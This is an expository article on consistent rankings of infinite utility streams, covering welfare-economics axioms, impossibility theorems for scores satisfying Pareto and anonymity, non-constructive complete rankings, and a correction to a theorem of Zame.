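# Consistent preferences over infinite futures and unlimited stakes

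## What does it take to rank infinite futures consistently?

Economists, philosophers and engineers sometimes have to compare futures that never end. A government chooses how much a nation should save, a game theorist studies players who meet every day forever, and a control engineer designs a system with no shutdown date. Finite futures can be compared by adding up each period's utility, a number that measures how good the period is, and preferring the larger total. With infinitely many periods, this method can fail even in simple cases. If one future gives utility 1 in every period and another gives 2, the second is better in every period, but both totals are infinite, so neither is larger. Other futures have no total at all. If utility alternates between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles.

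The question of what should replace addition goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save if the community goes on for ever. The usual way to make an infinite total finite is discounting, which multiplies each period's utility by a fixed number between 0 and 1, the discount factor, once for every period that has passed. At a factor of 0.9, the two futures above total 10 and 20, so the second ranks higher. Ramsey worked through a discounted case later in the paper, but he called discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination", so he needed another way to deal with the infinite total.

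Ramsey assumed that the enjoyment a community can obtain has a ceiling, which he called Bliss, and added up how far each period falls short of it. A nation that reaches Bliss, or approaches it fast enough, has a finite total shortfall, and the best plan is the one with the smallest total. Under that plan, the amount saved in a year times the utility of one more pound of spending should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. In Ramsey's illustration, Bliss is 8 units of utility, and a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Spending the other £200 gives the family 3 units, which is 5 short of Bliss. An extra pound of spending would add about a sixtieth of a unit, and 300 times a sixtieth equals the 5-unit gap.

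This works because Ramsey only has to compare futures that get close to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 3, the constant futures of 1 and 2 fall short by 2 and 1 in every period. Both shortfalls add up to infinity, so comparing totals again fails to rank the two futures.

### Rankings and scores

Later writers mostly begin with comparisons instead of totals. A *stream* is an infinite sequence of utilities, one for each period, and represents one possible future. A *ranking* is a relation "at least as good as" between streams that is reflexive (every stream is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). Two streams are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. One stream is better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. Transitivity keeps preferences consistent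 by ruling out cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

Nothing in this definition obliges the agent to compare everything. A ranking that does compare every pair of options is *complete*, which is a separate and much stronger demand. Nor does the definition mention numbers. A *score* is a real number given to each option so that better options, and only they, get higher numbers. (Total utility would be a natural score if it were always finite.) It is easy to assume that a consistent agent must have scores somewhere in the background, and three streams are enough to show otherwise:

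- A = (2, 2, 2, 2, ...)
- B = (1, 1, 1, 1, ...)
- C = (0, 3, 0, 3, ...)

A very cautious rule counts one stream as at least as good as another if and only if its utility is at least as high in every period. Under this rule, A is better than B. C is worse than both in the first period and better than both in the second, so the rule leaves C unranked against either. The resulting ranking is reflexive, transitive and free of contradiction, but no scores can represent it. C is neither better nor worse than A, so their scores would have to be equal, and the same is true of C and B. A and B would then have equal scores, but A is better than B and needs a higher one. "Unranked" also cannot mean "equally good", because if C were exactly as good as both A and B, transitivity would make A and B equally good.

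A complete ranking of a finite list always has scores, because each option's score can be the number of options on the list it is at least as good as. Counting doesn't work with infinitely many streams, and Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that some otherwise attractive complete rankings of streams have no scores. In the standard economics terms, which *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) uses, a ranking, complete or not, is a social welfare relation, a complete ranking is a social welfare order, and a score is a social welfare function.

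### What a ranking should respect

A ranking that counts all streams as equally good is consistent under the definition, but absurd. Economists therefore add conditions, called axioms, that a sensible ranking must meet. Two of them concern improvements and are named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

*Strong Pareto* requires ranking one stream above another if it is at least as good in every period and better in at least one. A single better period is therefore enough to rank (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) above (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). *Weak Pareto* requires this only when the stream is better in every period. It ranks (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...) but doesn't determine how (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) compares with (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). Any ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto also satisfies Weak Pareto.

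Even weak Pareto rules out comparing streams by their long-run averages, the first repair most people think of. Averages do rank the constant stream of 2 above the constant stream of 1. The standard criticism, repeated in Jonsson (2017), *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, is that improvements in any finite number of periods don't change the average, so the one good day makes no difference and strong Pareto fails. Weak Pareto also fails, because the stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) is better than (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) in every period, yet both have a long-run average of 0.

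Economists are still studying conditions that fall between the two axioms. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) studies a condition that applies when one future is better than another in all but finitely many periods, as with (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) against (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). Which scores can exist depends a good deal on how sensitive to improvement they are required to be.

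The remaining axiom, *finite anonymity*, requires that rearranging finitely many periods leaves a stream equally good. So (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 0, 1, 1, ...) are equally good, since the bad day has only moved from first to second place. The axiom is limited to finitely many periods because extending it to all infinite rearrangements would contradict strong Pareto. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so the first can be rearranged into the second. The extended axiom would therefore make them equally good, but strong Pareto makes the second better because the streams differ only in the second period, where it has a one instead of a zero.

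Together with transitivity, the axioms yield comparisons that none of them gives alone. For example, they imply that (0, 2, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...). Strong Pareto does not rank these streams directly, because each is ahead in one of the first two periods. But swapping the first two periods of the first stream gives (2, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...), which is as good as the original by finite anonymity and better than (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) by strong Pareto.

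This reasoning cannot rank some simple pairs of streams, such as (3, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...). No finite rearrangement makes either stream at least as high as the other in every period, because the first always contains a 3 and a 0. Someone who adds up the values would prefer the first, since 3 + 0 is more than 1 + 1, while someone who cares most about avoiding the worst periods would prefer the second. Strong Pareto and finite anonymity are compatible with either preference.

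The axioms also create the subject's main difficulty. In their survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) trace most impossibility results to a tension between Pareto and anonymity.

### Many generations or one patient agent

Economists wrote these axioms with a planner in mind. In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) describe infinitely many generations living one after another. Someone has already worked out how to sum well-being within each generation, so the nth number in a stream is the utility of generation n, and the planner has to compare these streams. A planner who cares about every generation will accept some version of Pareto, and one who does not want to favour anyone for their date of birth will accept finite anonymity.

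An agent ranking its own possible futures faces a different moral problem from a planner ranking futures for many generations, but the mathematical problem is the same. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points this out for repeated games. The nth number now stands for the payoff one agent receives in period n instead of the utility of generation n. Respect for Pareto then means that the agent prefers higher payoffs to lower ones. Finite anonymity means that the agent does not mind in which order any finite set of payoffs arrives, which Zame calls perfect patience. Any theorem about which rankings exist for the fair planner therefore also applies to the patient agent, which makes this debate in welfare economics relevant to agents.

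Jonsson applies the same two readings to Markov decision problems, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly observes the state of a system, picks an action and receives a reward, after which the system moves to a new state with some probability. The rewards may be payouts to a consumer who lives forever or the utilities of future generations. Under his version of anonymity, swapping two entries leaves a stream equally good, and repeated swaps produce every finite rearrangement. For the consumer, this means a discount factor of exactly 1, so a unit of reward at any later time is worth the same as a unit now. Jonsson also notes that the total value of a plan of action is typically infinite at this factor, so a patient agent will normally face the problem with adding up rewards.

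The justification does not carry over. A planner who breaks finite anonymity treats some people as worth less because they come later. An agent who would rather have the good day first may just be impatient, and it is much less clear what is wrong with that. Ramsey seems to have been drawn to both attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), he was more sympathetic to discounting in an earlier talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, than in his 1928 paper. He may have changed his mind. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests instead that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and the right rate for a society in the paper, which would make the two consistent. For an individual agent, then, the theorems are best read as showing what follows if the agent is perfectly patient.

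Both readings also assume that utilities in different periods are measured on a common scale. The Pareto axioms require only comparisons within a period, such as one stream's utility on Tuesday with another's on the same day, but finite anonymity requires a utility of 1 on Tuesday to be worth the same as a 1 on Friday. A planner would be comparing different people, and an agent would be comparing stages of one life. Anyone who doubts that such comparisons make sense has a reason to reject finite anonymity that doesn't depend on any theorem.

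### Gambles and unlimited stakes

All the futures above were certain, but real choices mostly involve risk. Preferences must then rank *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes, possibly infinitely many of them. An outcome may itself be an entire stream. In *On infinite ethics*, Joe Carlsmith says the hard part of the subject is valuing infinite outcomes and, in particular, lotteries over them.

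Expected utility theory, the standard theory of risk, ranks lotteries by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the products. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when an agent's preferences take this form, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) restates their conditions. Strict preferences must be free of cycles and come from a complete ranking. They must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is preferred. The last condition is continuity, which means roughly that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. An agent who meets these conditions acts as if it assigned a utility to every outcome and maximised expected utility. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit,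 as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

This gives "twice as good" a definite meaning, based on the risks an agent would take. Suppose someone finds one year in Rome exactly as good as a coin flip between two years there and none. If spending no years there has value zero, two years are worth twice as much to that person as one. A more cautious person would prefer the certain year to the coin flip, so for them two years are worth less than twice as much as one.

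It also allows a definition of unlimited value that does not assume a utility function. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility Results for Unbounded Utilities* (2022) defines unbounded utility by an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent would trade the first outcome for a one-half chance of the second, trade that chance for a one-quarter chance of the third, and so on without end. Expected utility theory works for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, because their expected utilities are finite. But a lottery with infinitely many outcomes can have infinite expected value, as in the St Petersburg lottery, where payoffs grow as fast as their probabilities shrink.

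Infinity can enter an agent's preferences in two independent ways. First, time may be endless even though each period's utility stays between 0 and 1. Zame proves his theorems for utility streams of this kind, with no chance involved. Second, an agent who is certain to live for only one day may care about prizes of any finite size. Every outcome is then finite, and the difficulty appears only in gambles over infinitely many outcomes.

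Total utility can have no upper limit even when the utility of each period is capped. One reader of Christiano's essay proposed avoiding its paradoxes by attaching a date to every outcome and capping the utility of each one. Under such a cap, a life of n periods at utility 1 each still has a total utility of n. So a perfectly patient agent who ranks gambles by expected total utility, and who might live for any finite number of periods, again faces outcomes with no upper limit of value.

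## Can every future be given a score if no period counts for more?

Every future can be given a score that satisfies either strong Pareto or finite anonymity, but it is difficult to find one that satisfies both. Discounted totals satisfy strong Pareto when utilities stay within fixed limits. Scoring a stream by its lowest utility satisfies finite anonymity, since that utility doesn't depend on the order of the periods.

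Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied continuous scores, meaning that a small enough change to a stream changes its score only slightly. He measured the size of a change in two ways, one of which was the largest difference in any single period. By that measure, going from (1, 1, 1, ...) to (0.99, 0.99, 0.99, ...) is a change of only 0.01, even though every period is affected. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, state his result that no score continuous by this measure satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity if utilities can take any value from 0 to 1.

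The argument starts with a list of all the fractions strictly between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, and so on. Putting a 0 in front of the list gives a stream x, and putting a 1 in front instead gives a stream y. Strong Pareto ranks y above x, because y is higher in the first period and equal to x in every other period.

Raising four of the utilities in x by 1/4 each turns 0 into 1/4, 1/4 into 1/2, 1/2 into 3/4 and 3/4 into 1. The new stream contains exactly the utilities of y, with four of them in different places, so finite anonymity makes it as good as y. The same argument works if a hundred utilities are raised by 1/100 each, or a million by one millionth each. Some streams arbitrarily close to x therefore have the same score as y. A continuous score would have to give x that score too, which contradicts strong Pareto.

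Giving up continuity doesn't solve the problem, even though neither patience nor a preference for higher payoffs seems to require it. Basu and Mitra (2003) showed in the first theorem of *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* that no score, continuous or not, satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity if there are at least two possible levels of utility. So the problem already arises for an agent whose days are simply good or bad. Adding more levels can't remove it, because the agent would still have to score the streams that use only two.

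### Too many gaps for the real line

The proof assumes that a suitable score exists and derives a contradiction. It uses the same list of fractions. For each real number z between 0 and 1, build a stream a(z) by giving period n a utility of 1 if the nth fraction on the list is below z, and 0 otherwise. Then build b(z) by changing the first 0 in a(z) to a 1. For z = 0.3 and z = 0.45, the streams begin like this:

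| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| a(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b(0.45) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Strong Pareto puts b(0.3) above a(0.3), so there is a gap between their scores, and likewise between the scores of a(0.45) and b(0.45). The proof has to show that these gaps don't overlap, meaning that a(0.45) scores higher than b(0.3).

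Strong Pareto can't compare those two streams directly, because b(0.3) is ahead in period 1 and a(0.45) is ahead in period 2. But swapping the first two periods of b(0.3) gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which by anonymity is exactly as good as b(0.3). The swapped stream is never ahead of a(0.45), and it is behind in period 7, because 2/5 lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Strong Pareto therefore ranks a(0.45) above the swapped stream, and so above b(0.3). The four scores, from lowest to highest, must be in the order a(0.3), b(0.3), a(0.45), b(0.45).

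The same reasoning works for any two numbers z and w with z smaller than w. Infinitely many fractions lie between them, and in each of their periods a(w) has a 1 and a(z) has a 0. The stream b(z) has only one more 1 than a(z). If a(w) also has a 1 in the period of that extra 1, strong Pareto applies without a swap. This happens with b(0.3) and a(0.6), because the extra 1 is in the period for 1/2, which is below 0.6. Otherwise, one swap moves the extra 1 into a period where a(w) also has a 1, and a(w) is still ahead in infinitely many others.

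Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own gap between scores, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap is an interval, so it contains a fraction, and separate gaps contain different fractions. Fractions can be put in a list, so the real numbers between 0 and 1 could be listed too, in the order of the fractions in their gaps. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list contains all of these real numbers, so the assumed score can't exist.

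Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero, in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, put the contradiction slightly differently. The score of a(z) has to increase with z, and it has to jump over a gap at every z. An increasing function can't jump at every z. Between any two of its values there is room for only finitely many jumps bigger than 1/10, finitely many bigger than 1/100, and so on, so the jumps can again be listed.

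Economists already knew this kind of failure from a simpler case, lexicographic preferences, which compare options on one feature and use a second only to break ties. Suppose someone ranks jobs by how healthy they are and uses pay only to break ties, with both features measured from 0 to 1. At each level of health, the best-paid job needs a higher score than the worst-paid one, and every healthier job needs a higher score than both. So there is again a separate gap between scores for every real number from 0 to 1. In Basu and Mitra's proof, z corresponds to health, and the one extra good day in b(z) corresponds to pay.

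### Asking for less

Someone might object that a single extra good day makes no difference in an endless life, so a score that ignores it is good enough. Crespo and his co-authors partly sympathize, since they think the welfare of infinitely many generations shouldn't depend on just one of them. They therefore replace strong Pareto with *infinite Pareto*, which applies only if no period is worse and infinitely many are better.

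There is still no score. The proof now needs a larger difference between the two streams for each z, so Crespo and colleagues choose a sequence of fractions that falls towards z and change the 0 to a 1 in every matching period. For z = 0.3, the sequence could be 0.4, 0.35, 0.325, and so on. For any number w greater than z, only finitely many of these fractions are at or above w, so finitely many swaps are enough. If w is 0.33, the proof needs two swaps, one for 0.4 and one for 0.35.

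They also weaken anonymity, using a condition adapted from Zame. Two rearrangements of the same stream may now have different scores. But if one stream beats another under the Pareto axiom, every finite rearrangement of the first must still score higher than every finite rearrangement of the second. An agent that prefers to have good days sooner could meet this condition if it used timing only to break ties. No score can represent that agent's preferences either, because the proof used the swap only to show that a(w) beats b(z), and the weaker condition still implies this.

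Dubey and colleagues weaken the requirement again, this time according to how common the improvements are. Their axiom, *upper asymptotic Pareto*, applies only if the share of periods improved so far keeps returning above some fixed positive level. They rule out a score by stretching each place on the list of fractions into a block of periods. The fourth fraction controls periods 7 to 24 and the fifth controls periods 25 to 120. The nth block makes up a share of 1 − 1/n of all periods up to its end, so the fifth makes up 96 of the first 120, or 80%. An improvement throughout infinitely many blocks therefore keeps bringing the share of improved periods back towards 100%. This means a score is impossible even if the axiom applies only to improvements that common.

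If the axiom applies only when the share of improved periods eventually *stays* above some positive level, whether such a score exists depends on which utility levels are possible. In 2019, Petri found an explicit formula for a score that satisfies this version of the axiom and finite anonymity, but the formula works only if the number of utility levels is finite.

### Which levels of utility leave room for a score?

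If utilities are whole numbers from 0 upwards, scoring each stream by its lowest utility satisfies both finite anonymity and weak Pareto, which applies only when one stream is better in every period. Finite anonymity holds because rearranging the periods doesn't change the lowest utility. Weak Pareto holds because if the better stream's lowest utility is 5, it has exactly 5 in some period, and the worse stream has less than 5 in that period, so the worse stream's score is below 5.

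That argument works only if the stream has a lowest utility that actually occurs. If every value from 0 to 1 is possible, a stream such as (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) can approach 0 without reaching it. Basu and Mitra's second theorem covers utilities of this kind and shows that no score exists even if strong Pareto is replaced with a weaker axiom called dominance. Crespo and his co-authors describe dominance as concerning improvements in finitely many periods or in all of them. No score that treats all periods equally can satisfy weak Pareto for these utilities either, though this follows most easily from a more general result.

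Dubey and Mitra (2011), in *On equitable social welfare functions satisfying the Weak Pareto Axiom*, showed that a score satisfying weak Pareto and finite anonymity exists if and only if the set of possible utility levels contains no subset ordered like the integers, which run on without end in both directions. Equivalently, every collection of levels must have a lowest or a highest member. The whole numbers from 0 upwards meet this condition because any collection of them has a lowest member, and the negative whole numbers meet it because any collection of them has a highest. The set of all integers does not meet it. Neither does the set of values from 0 to 1, because it includes the levels ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ..., which have neither a lowest nor a highest member.

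A variant of the earlier proof shows why such a set rules out a score. Suppose any integer can be a utility. For each z between 0 and 1, we build a stream c(z). If the nth fraction on the list is below z, period n gets nz, rounded down. Otherwise it gets n(1 − z), rounded down and then negated. For example, c(0.3) begins (0, −1, −2, 1, −3, 1, −4, ...) and c(0.45) begins (0, 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, 3, ...). Adding 1 to every period of c(0.3) gives a stream d(0.3) that begins (1, 0, −1, 2, −2, 2, −3, ...) and is better than c(0.3) by weak Pareto.

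To keep the gaps apart, c(0.45) must score higher than d(0.3). It has higher utility than d(0.3) from some period on, since the difference between them grows with n, but not in some early periods. In period 1, for example, it has 0 against 1, while in period 7 it has 3 against −3. Swapping its utilities in those two periods gives it 3 against 1 in period 1 and 0 against −3 in period 7, so it is ahead in both. Each of the finitely many bad periods can have its own swap, because infinitely many fractions lie between 0.3 and 0.45 and the contrast grows along the list. After these swaps, c(0.45) is ahead in every period and weak Pareto applies. Every z again has its own gap, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

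Whether a score exists depends only on how the possible utility levels are ordered. Capping utility doesn't help, because the integers can be squeezed between 0 and 1 without changing their order. A score can exist even with infinitely many levels. Suppose the levels are 0, 1/6, 1/4, ..., rising towards 1/2, together with 1, 5/6, 3/4, ..., falling towards 1/2. Any collection of these has a lowest or a highest member, so a score exists. Dubey and Mitra's score is a weighted average of the floor that a stream's utilities never go below and the ceiling that they never go above.

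### Counting the worst days

Both the lowest-utility score and the floor-and-ceiling score are crude. The lowest-utility score is the same for (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), because the lowest utility in each is 1, although the first stream is better on every day but one. Rankings under the floor-and-ceiling score can also change as time passes. The streams (1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...) and (1/2, 3/4, 4/5, ...) tie at first, because both have a floor of 1/2 and a ceiling of 1. After the first day, the remaining floors are 2/3 and 3/4, so the second stream ranks higher. The agent has no reason to change its ranking, since the day that passed was the same in both streams.

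Ram Sewak Dubey and Giorgio Laguzzi fix both problems in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, dated October 2026. Their axiom, *almost weak Pareto*, applies when no period is worse and all but finitely many are better. They prove that a score satisfying it and finite anonymity exists for exactly the same sets of utility levels as under weak Pareto, a weaker axiom.

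When the utility levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the first step in scoring a stream is to count the periods at each level, starting from 1. Once a level occurs infinitely often, that level and every level above it are given the count ∞. The stream (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) has the counts (1, ∞, ∞, ...), and the stream (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) has (∞, ∞, ∞, ...). The better of two streams is the one with the smaller count at the first level where their counts differ, so (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...).

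This comparison is lexicographic, like the one between health and pay, but it does have a score. The counts can only be whole numbers or ∞, so a single list of benchmarks is enough to separate any two streams that are not equally good. Each benchmark is a finite run of whole numbers followed by ∞ in every later place, such as (0, 3, ∞, ∞, ...). Whenever one stream is better than another, it equals or beats some benchmark that the worse one does not. A stream gets 1/2 for equaling or beating the first benchmark on the list, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on, and its score is the total. The better stream gets every amount that the worse one gets and at least one more, so its score is always higher.

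The score also stays consistent as time passes, since deleting a first period that two streams share never changes which is better. Rearranging a stream's periods, even infinitely many of them, never changes its score, a property that is incompatible with strong Pareto.

But it ignores a lot. The streams (1, 1000, 1, 1000, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) get the same score, because level 1 occurs infinitely often in both and the counting stops there. Raising every second day from 1 to 1000 forever therefore doesn't change the score. The stream (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) also scores higher than (1, 1000, 1000, 1000, ...), because the second contains a single day at level 1. An agent that used this score would accept level 2 instead of 1000 on every later day to avoid level 1 on the first.

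Putting the worst-off first has more to do with which levels are available than with ethics. When the levels are −1, −2, −3 and so on, there is no worst level to start from, so Dubey and Laguzzi reverse the construction. The score then counts the *best* days first, and nothing below the first level that occurs infinitely often affects it. The stream (−1, −1000, −1, −1000, ...) therefore ties with (−1, −1, −1, −1, ...), despite its terrible days.

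The table lists the known results for scores that also satisfy finite anonymity. In each row, the Pareto axiom applies only if no period is worse. "Share" means the fraction of periods so far that are better.

| The stream must score higher if ... | Sets of two or more levels that allow a score |
|---|---|
| at least one period is better (strong Pareto) | none |
| infinitely many periods are better (infinite Pareto) | none |
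| the share keeps returning above some positive level | none |
| the share eventually stays above some positive level | finite sets only |
| the share approaches 100% | finite sets only |
| all but finitely many periods are better (almost weak Pareto) | sets with no subset ordered like the integers |
| every period is better (weak Pareto) | sets with no subset ordered like the integers |

### Rankings without scores

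None of these results shows that a patient agent's preferences must be inconsistent. The streams in Basu and Mitra's proof can be ranked by z, with larger z better and b(z) better than a(z) for the same z. This ranking is complete on those streams and has no cycles. It can't be represented by real-number scores because each z would need its own interval between the scores of a(z) and b(z), and the real line can't hold uncountably many non-overlapping intervals.

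The proof also requires a pair of streams for every real number between 0 and 1. If an agent only has to compare futures from a fixed list, even an infinite one, any complete ranking of that list can be given a score by the same method as with the benchmarks. A future gets 1/2 if it is at least as good as the first future on the list, another 1/4 if it is at least as good as the second, and so on.

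Without a score, a planner can no longer use the standard techniques for finding the best policy, which maximise a number subject to constraints, as Dubey and his co-authors point out. The planner can still compare policies in pairs if there is a usable rule for doing so. One such rule is overtaking, which ranks one stream above another if the first stream's running total is ahead from some period on. Crespo and his co-authors show that no score satisfying finite anonymity can preserve its rankings. Overtaking leaves some pairs unranked, but a ranking can be complete without scores. Svensson proved in 1980 that, for utilities between 0 and 1, some complete ranking satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

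## Can a complete ranking exist without scores, and can it be described?

Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that no scores can represent Svensson's complete ranking, so he had to prove that the ranking exists without writing down a scoring function. His proof has two steps. The first ranks stream y above stream x if some rearrangement of finitely many periods makes y at least as good as x in every period and better in at least one. It treats two streams as equally good if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. This rule satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2020) calls it the Suppes-Sen principle.

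It leaves many pairs unranked, including these two:

- a = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- b = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

To match b, a would need a good day in every even period, but a finite rearrangement can move only finitely many good days. For the same reason, no finite rearrangement of b can match a.

Svensson's second step fills these gaps with a lemma that goes back to Edward Szpilrajn in 1930. By this lemma, any ranking has a complete extension, meaning a complete ranking that keeps all the strict preferences and ties of the original. Filling one gap is simple. Suppose we put a above b. By transitivity, every stream ranked at or above a must then go above every stream ranked at or below b. For example, (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) must go above (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would require b to have already been ranked at or above a, and the two were unranked.

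Filling the gaps is difficult because there are uncountably many, and each decision affects which others are still open. Szpilrajn's lemma deals with all of them by using the axiom of choice, which Ernst Zermelo formulated in 1904. For any collection of non-empty sets, however large, this axiom guarantees a function that picks one member from each set, but it gives no method for finding that function.

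Mathematicians often need only a weaker principle, the axiom of dependent choice. If every option in a set has a permissible successor in the set, this axiom guarantees an infinite sequence in which each option is followed by one of its permissible successors. The Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard axioms of set theory, already guarantee such sequences of any finite length. According to Zame, dependent choice is enough for almost all of formal economics and for all of classical analysis, including the proof that every bounded sequence of numbers has a convergent subsequence.

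In 2003, the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity without using the axiom of choice or something like it. Zame confirmed this for utilities between 0 and 1, though the first of the four main theorems in his paper is false.

### The false theorem

The false theorem concerns how many pairs of streams a ranking can leave tied or unranked. Zame measures this with random streams, in which each period's utility is an independent draw from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. A statement holds for *almost all* pairs if it holds with probability 1 for two independent random streams.

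The Suppes-Sen principle ranks almost no pairs of streams. The chance that one random stream is at least as good as another is 1/2 in the first period, 1/4 in both of the first two periods, and 0 in all periods. Allowing finite rearrangements doesn't change this, because there are only countably many of them, and countably many events of probability 0 have a combined probability of 0.

Zame's Theorem 1 extends this to every ranking that satisfies finite anonymity. According to the theorem, almost all pairs are tied or unranked, even if the ranking does not satisfy Pareto. If the ranking is complete, almost all pairs would therefore be tied, and a perfectly patient agent would be indifferent between almost any two futures.

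Greinecker and Nielsen disproved the theorem with a counterexample. Their correction appeared in the May 2026 issue of Theoretical Economics, the journal that had published Zame's paper. The abstract of Zame's paper still contains the false claim, and other writers have repeated it in summaries.

The counterexample is a small change to Svensson's construction. Greinecker and Nielsen group each stream with all its finite rearrangements. They rank these groups by the Suppes-Sen principle, then extend the result to a complete ranking without ties between different groups, whereas Svensson's extension may add such ties. Two streams are therefore equally good only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. A given stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, and a random stream has probability 0 of being any one of them. The ranking therefore strictly ranks almost all pairs while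 satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity, the opposite of what Theorem 1 claims.

The mistake in Zame's proof involves sets too irregular to have a probability. Mathematicians measure any set by comparing it with *Borel sets*, which they build in countably many steps from simple conditions on single periods. The set's *inner measure* is the largest probability of any Borel set inside it, and its *outer measure* is the smallest probability of any Borel set that covers it. If the two are equal, the set is *measurable* and their common value is its probability.

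Zame considered the set of pairs in which the first stream is better and the set of pairs in which the second is better. He showed correctly that each set has inner measure 0, but then concluded that their union does too, which doesn't follow. Two sets can each be too irregular to contain any Borel set of positive probability and still together fill almost the whole space. In Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking, both sets have inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, and their union contains almost all pairs.

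The step is valid if both sets are measurable, because the probabilities of measurable sets that don't overlap can be added. Zame's other theorems use Theorem 1 only in that case, so they still hold. A restricted version of Theorem 1 also holds. If a ranking satisfies finite anonymity and its strict preferences form a measurable set, almost all pairs are tied or unranked.

The restricted version applies to familiar explicit rules. Two random streams almost certainly both have a long-run average of 1/2, so comparing averages doesn't rank one above the other. Overtaking almost certainly leaves them unranked too, because the two streams keep trading the lead in running totals forever. But such pairs are unusually hard to rank because both streams come from the same distribution. If one stream's utilities lay between 0.2 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 0.8, the averages would be 0.6 and 0.4,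 and both rules would almost certainly rank the first stream higher. The theorem is less of a problem for an agent whose options differ like this.

### Why the ranking can't be measurable

By Theorem 2, a complete ranking of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 cannot be measurable if it satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto. A ranking is measurable if the set of pairs whose first stream is at least as good as the second is measurable.

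The proof starts from the assumption that such a ranking is measurable. Then there is a definite probability p that the first of two random streams is better than the second. By symmetry, the second is better with the same probability, so p can't be more than 1/2.

Zame then uses the Hewitt-Savage zero-one law, which states that if finite rearrangements never move a stream into or out of a measurable set, a random stream belongs to that set with probability 0 or 1. To see why, suppose we predict whether a random stream belongs to the set from its first n periods. If n is large enough, the chance of error is as small as we like. Exchanging the first n periods with the next n doesn't affect whether the stream belongs, so the next n periods allow an equally good prediction. The two blocks are independent, so the chance that both predictions are "yes" is the product of their separate chances.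 Both predictions are almost always right, so the probability of belonging to the set must equal its own square, which means it is 0 or 1.

Finite anonymity implies that rearranging a stream never changes whether it is worse than a given stream x. So the streams worse than x have a combined probability of 0 or 1. Rearranging x doesn't change this probability, so the law applies again, and the probability is either 0 for almost every x or 1 for almost every x. This makes p either 0 or 1, and since p is at most 1/2, it must be 0. Almost all pairs are therefore tied, so we can choose a stream, called the benchmark, that ties with almost every other.

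The contradiction is easiest to see when a coin flip decides whether each day is good or bad. Suppose we reverse the first day of every stream that ties with the benchmark. The reversed streams are together as likely as the originals, so they also have a combined probability of 1. But under strong Pareto, which Zame uses here, reversing a day makes a stream better or worse, so none of the reversed streams still ties with the benchmark. The original and reversed streams therefore form two sets that don't overlap, each with probability 1, which is impossible.

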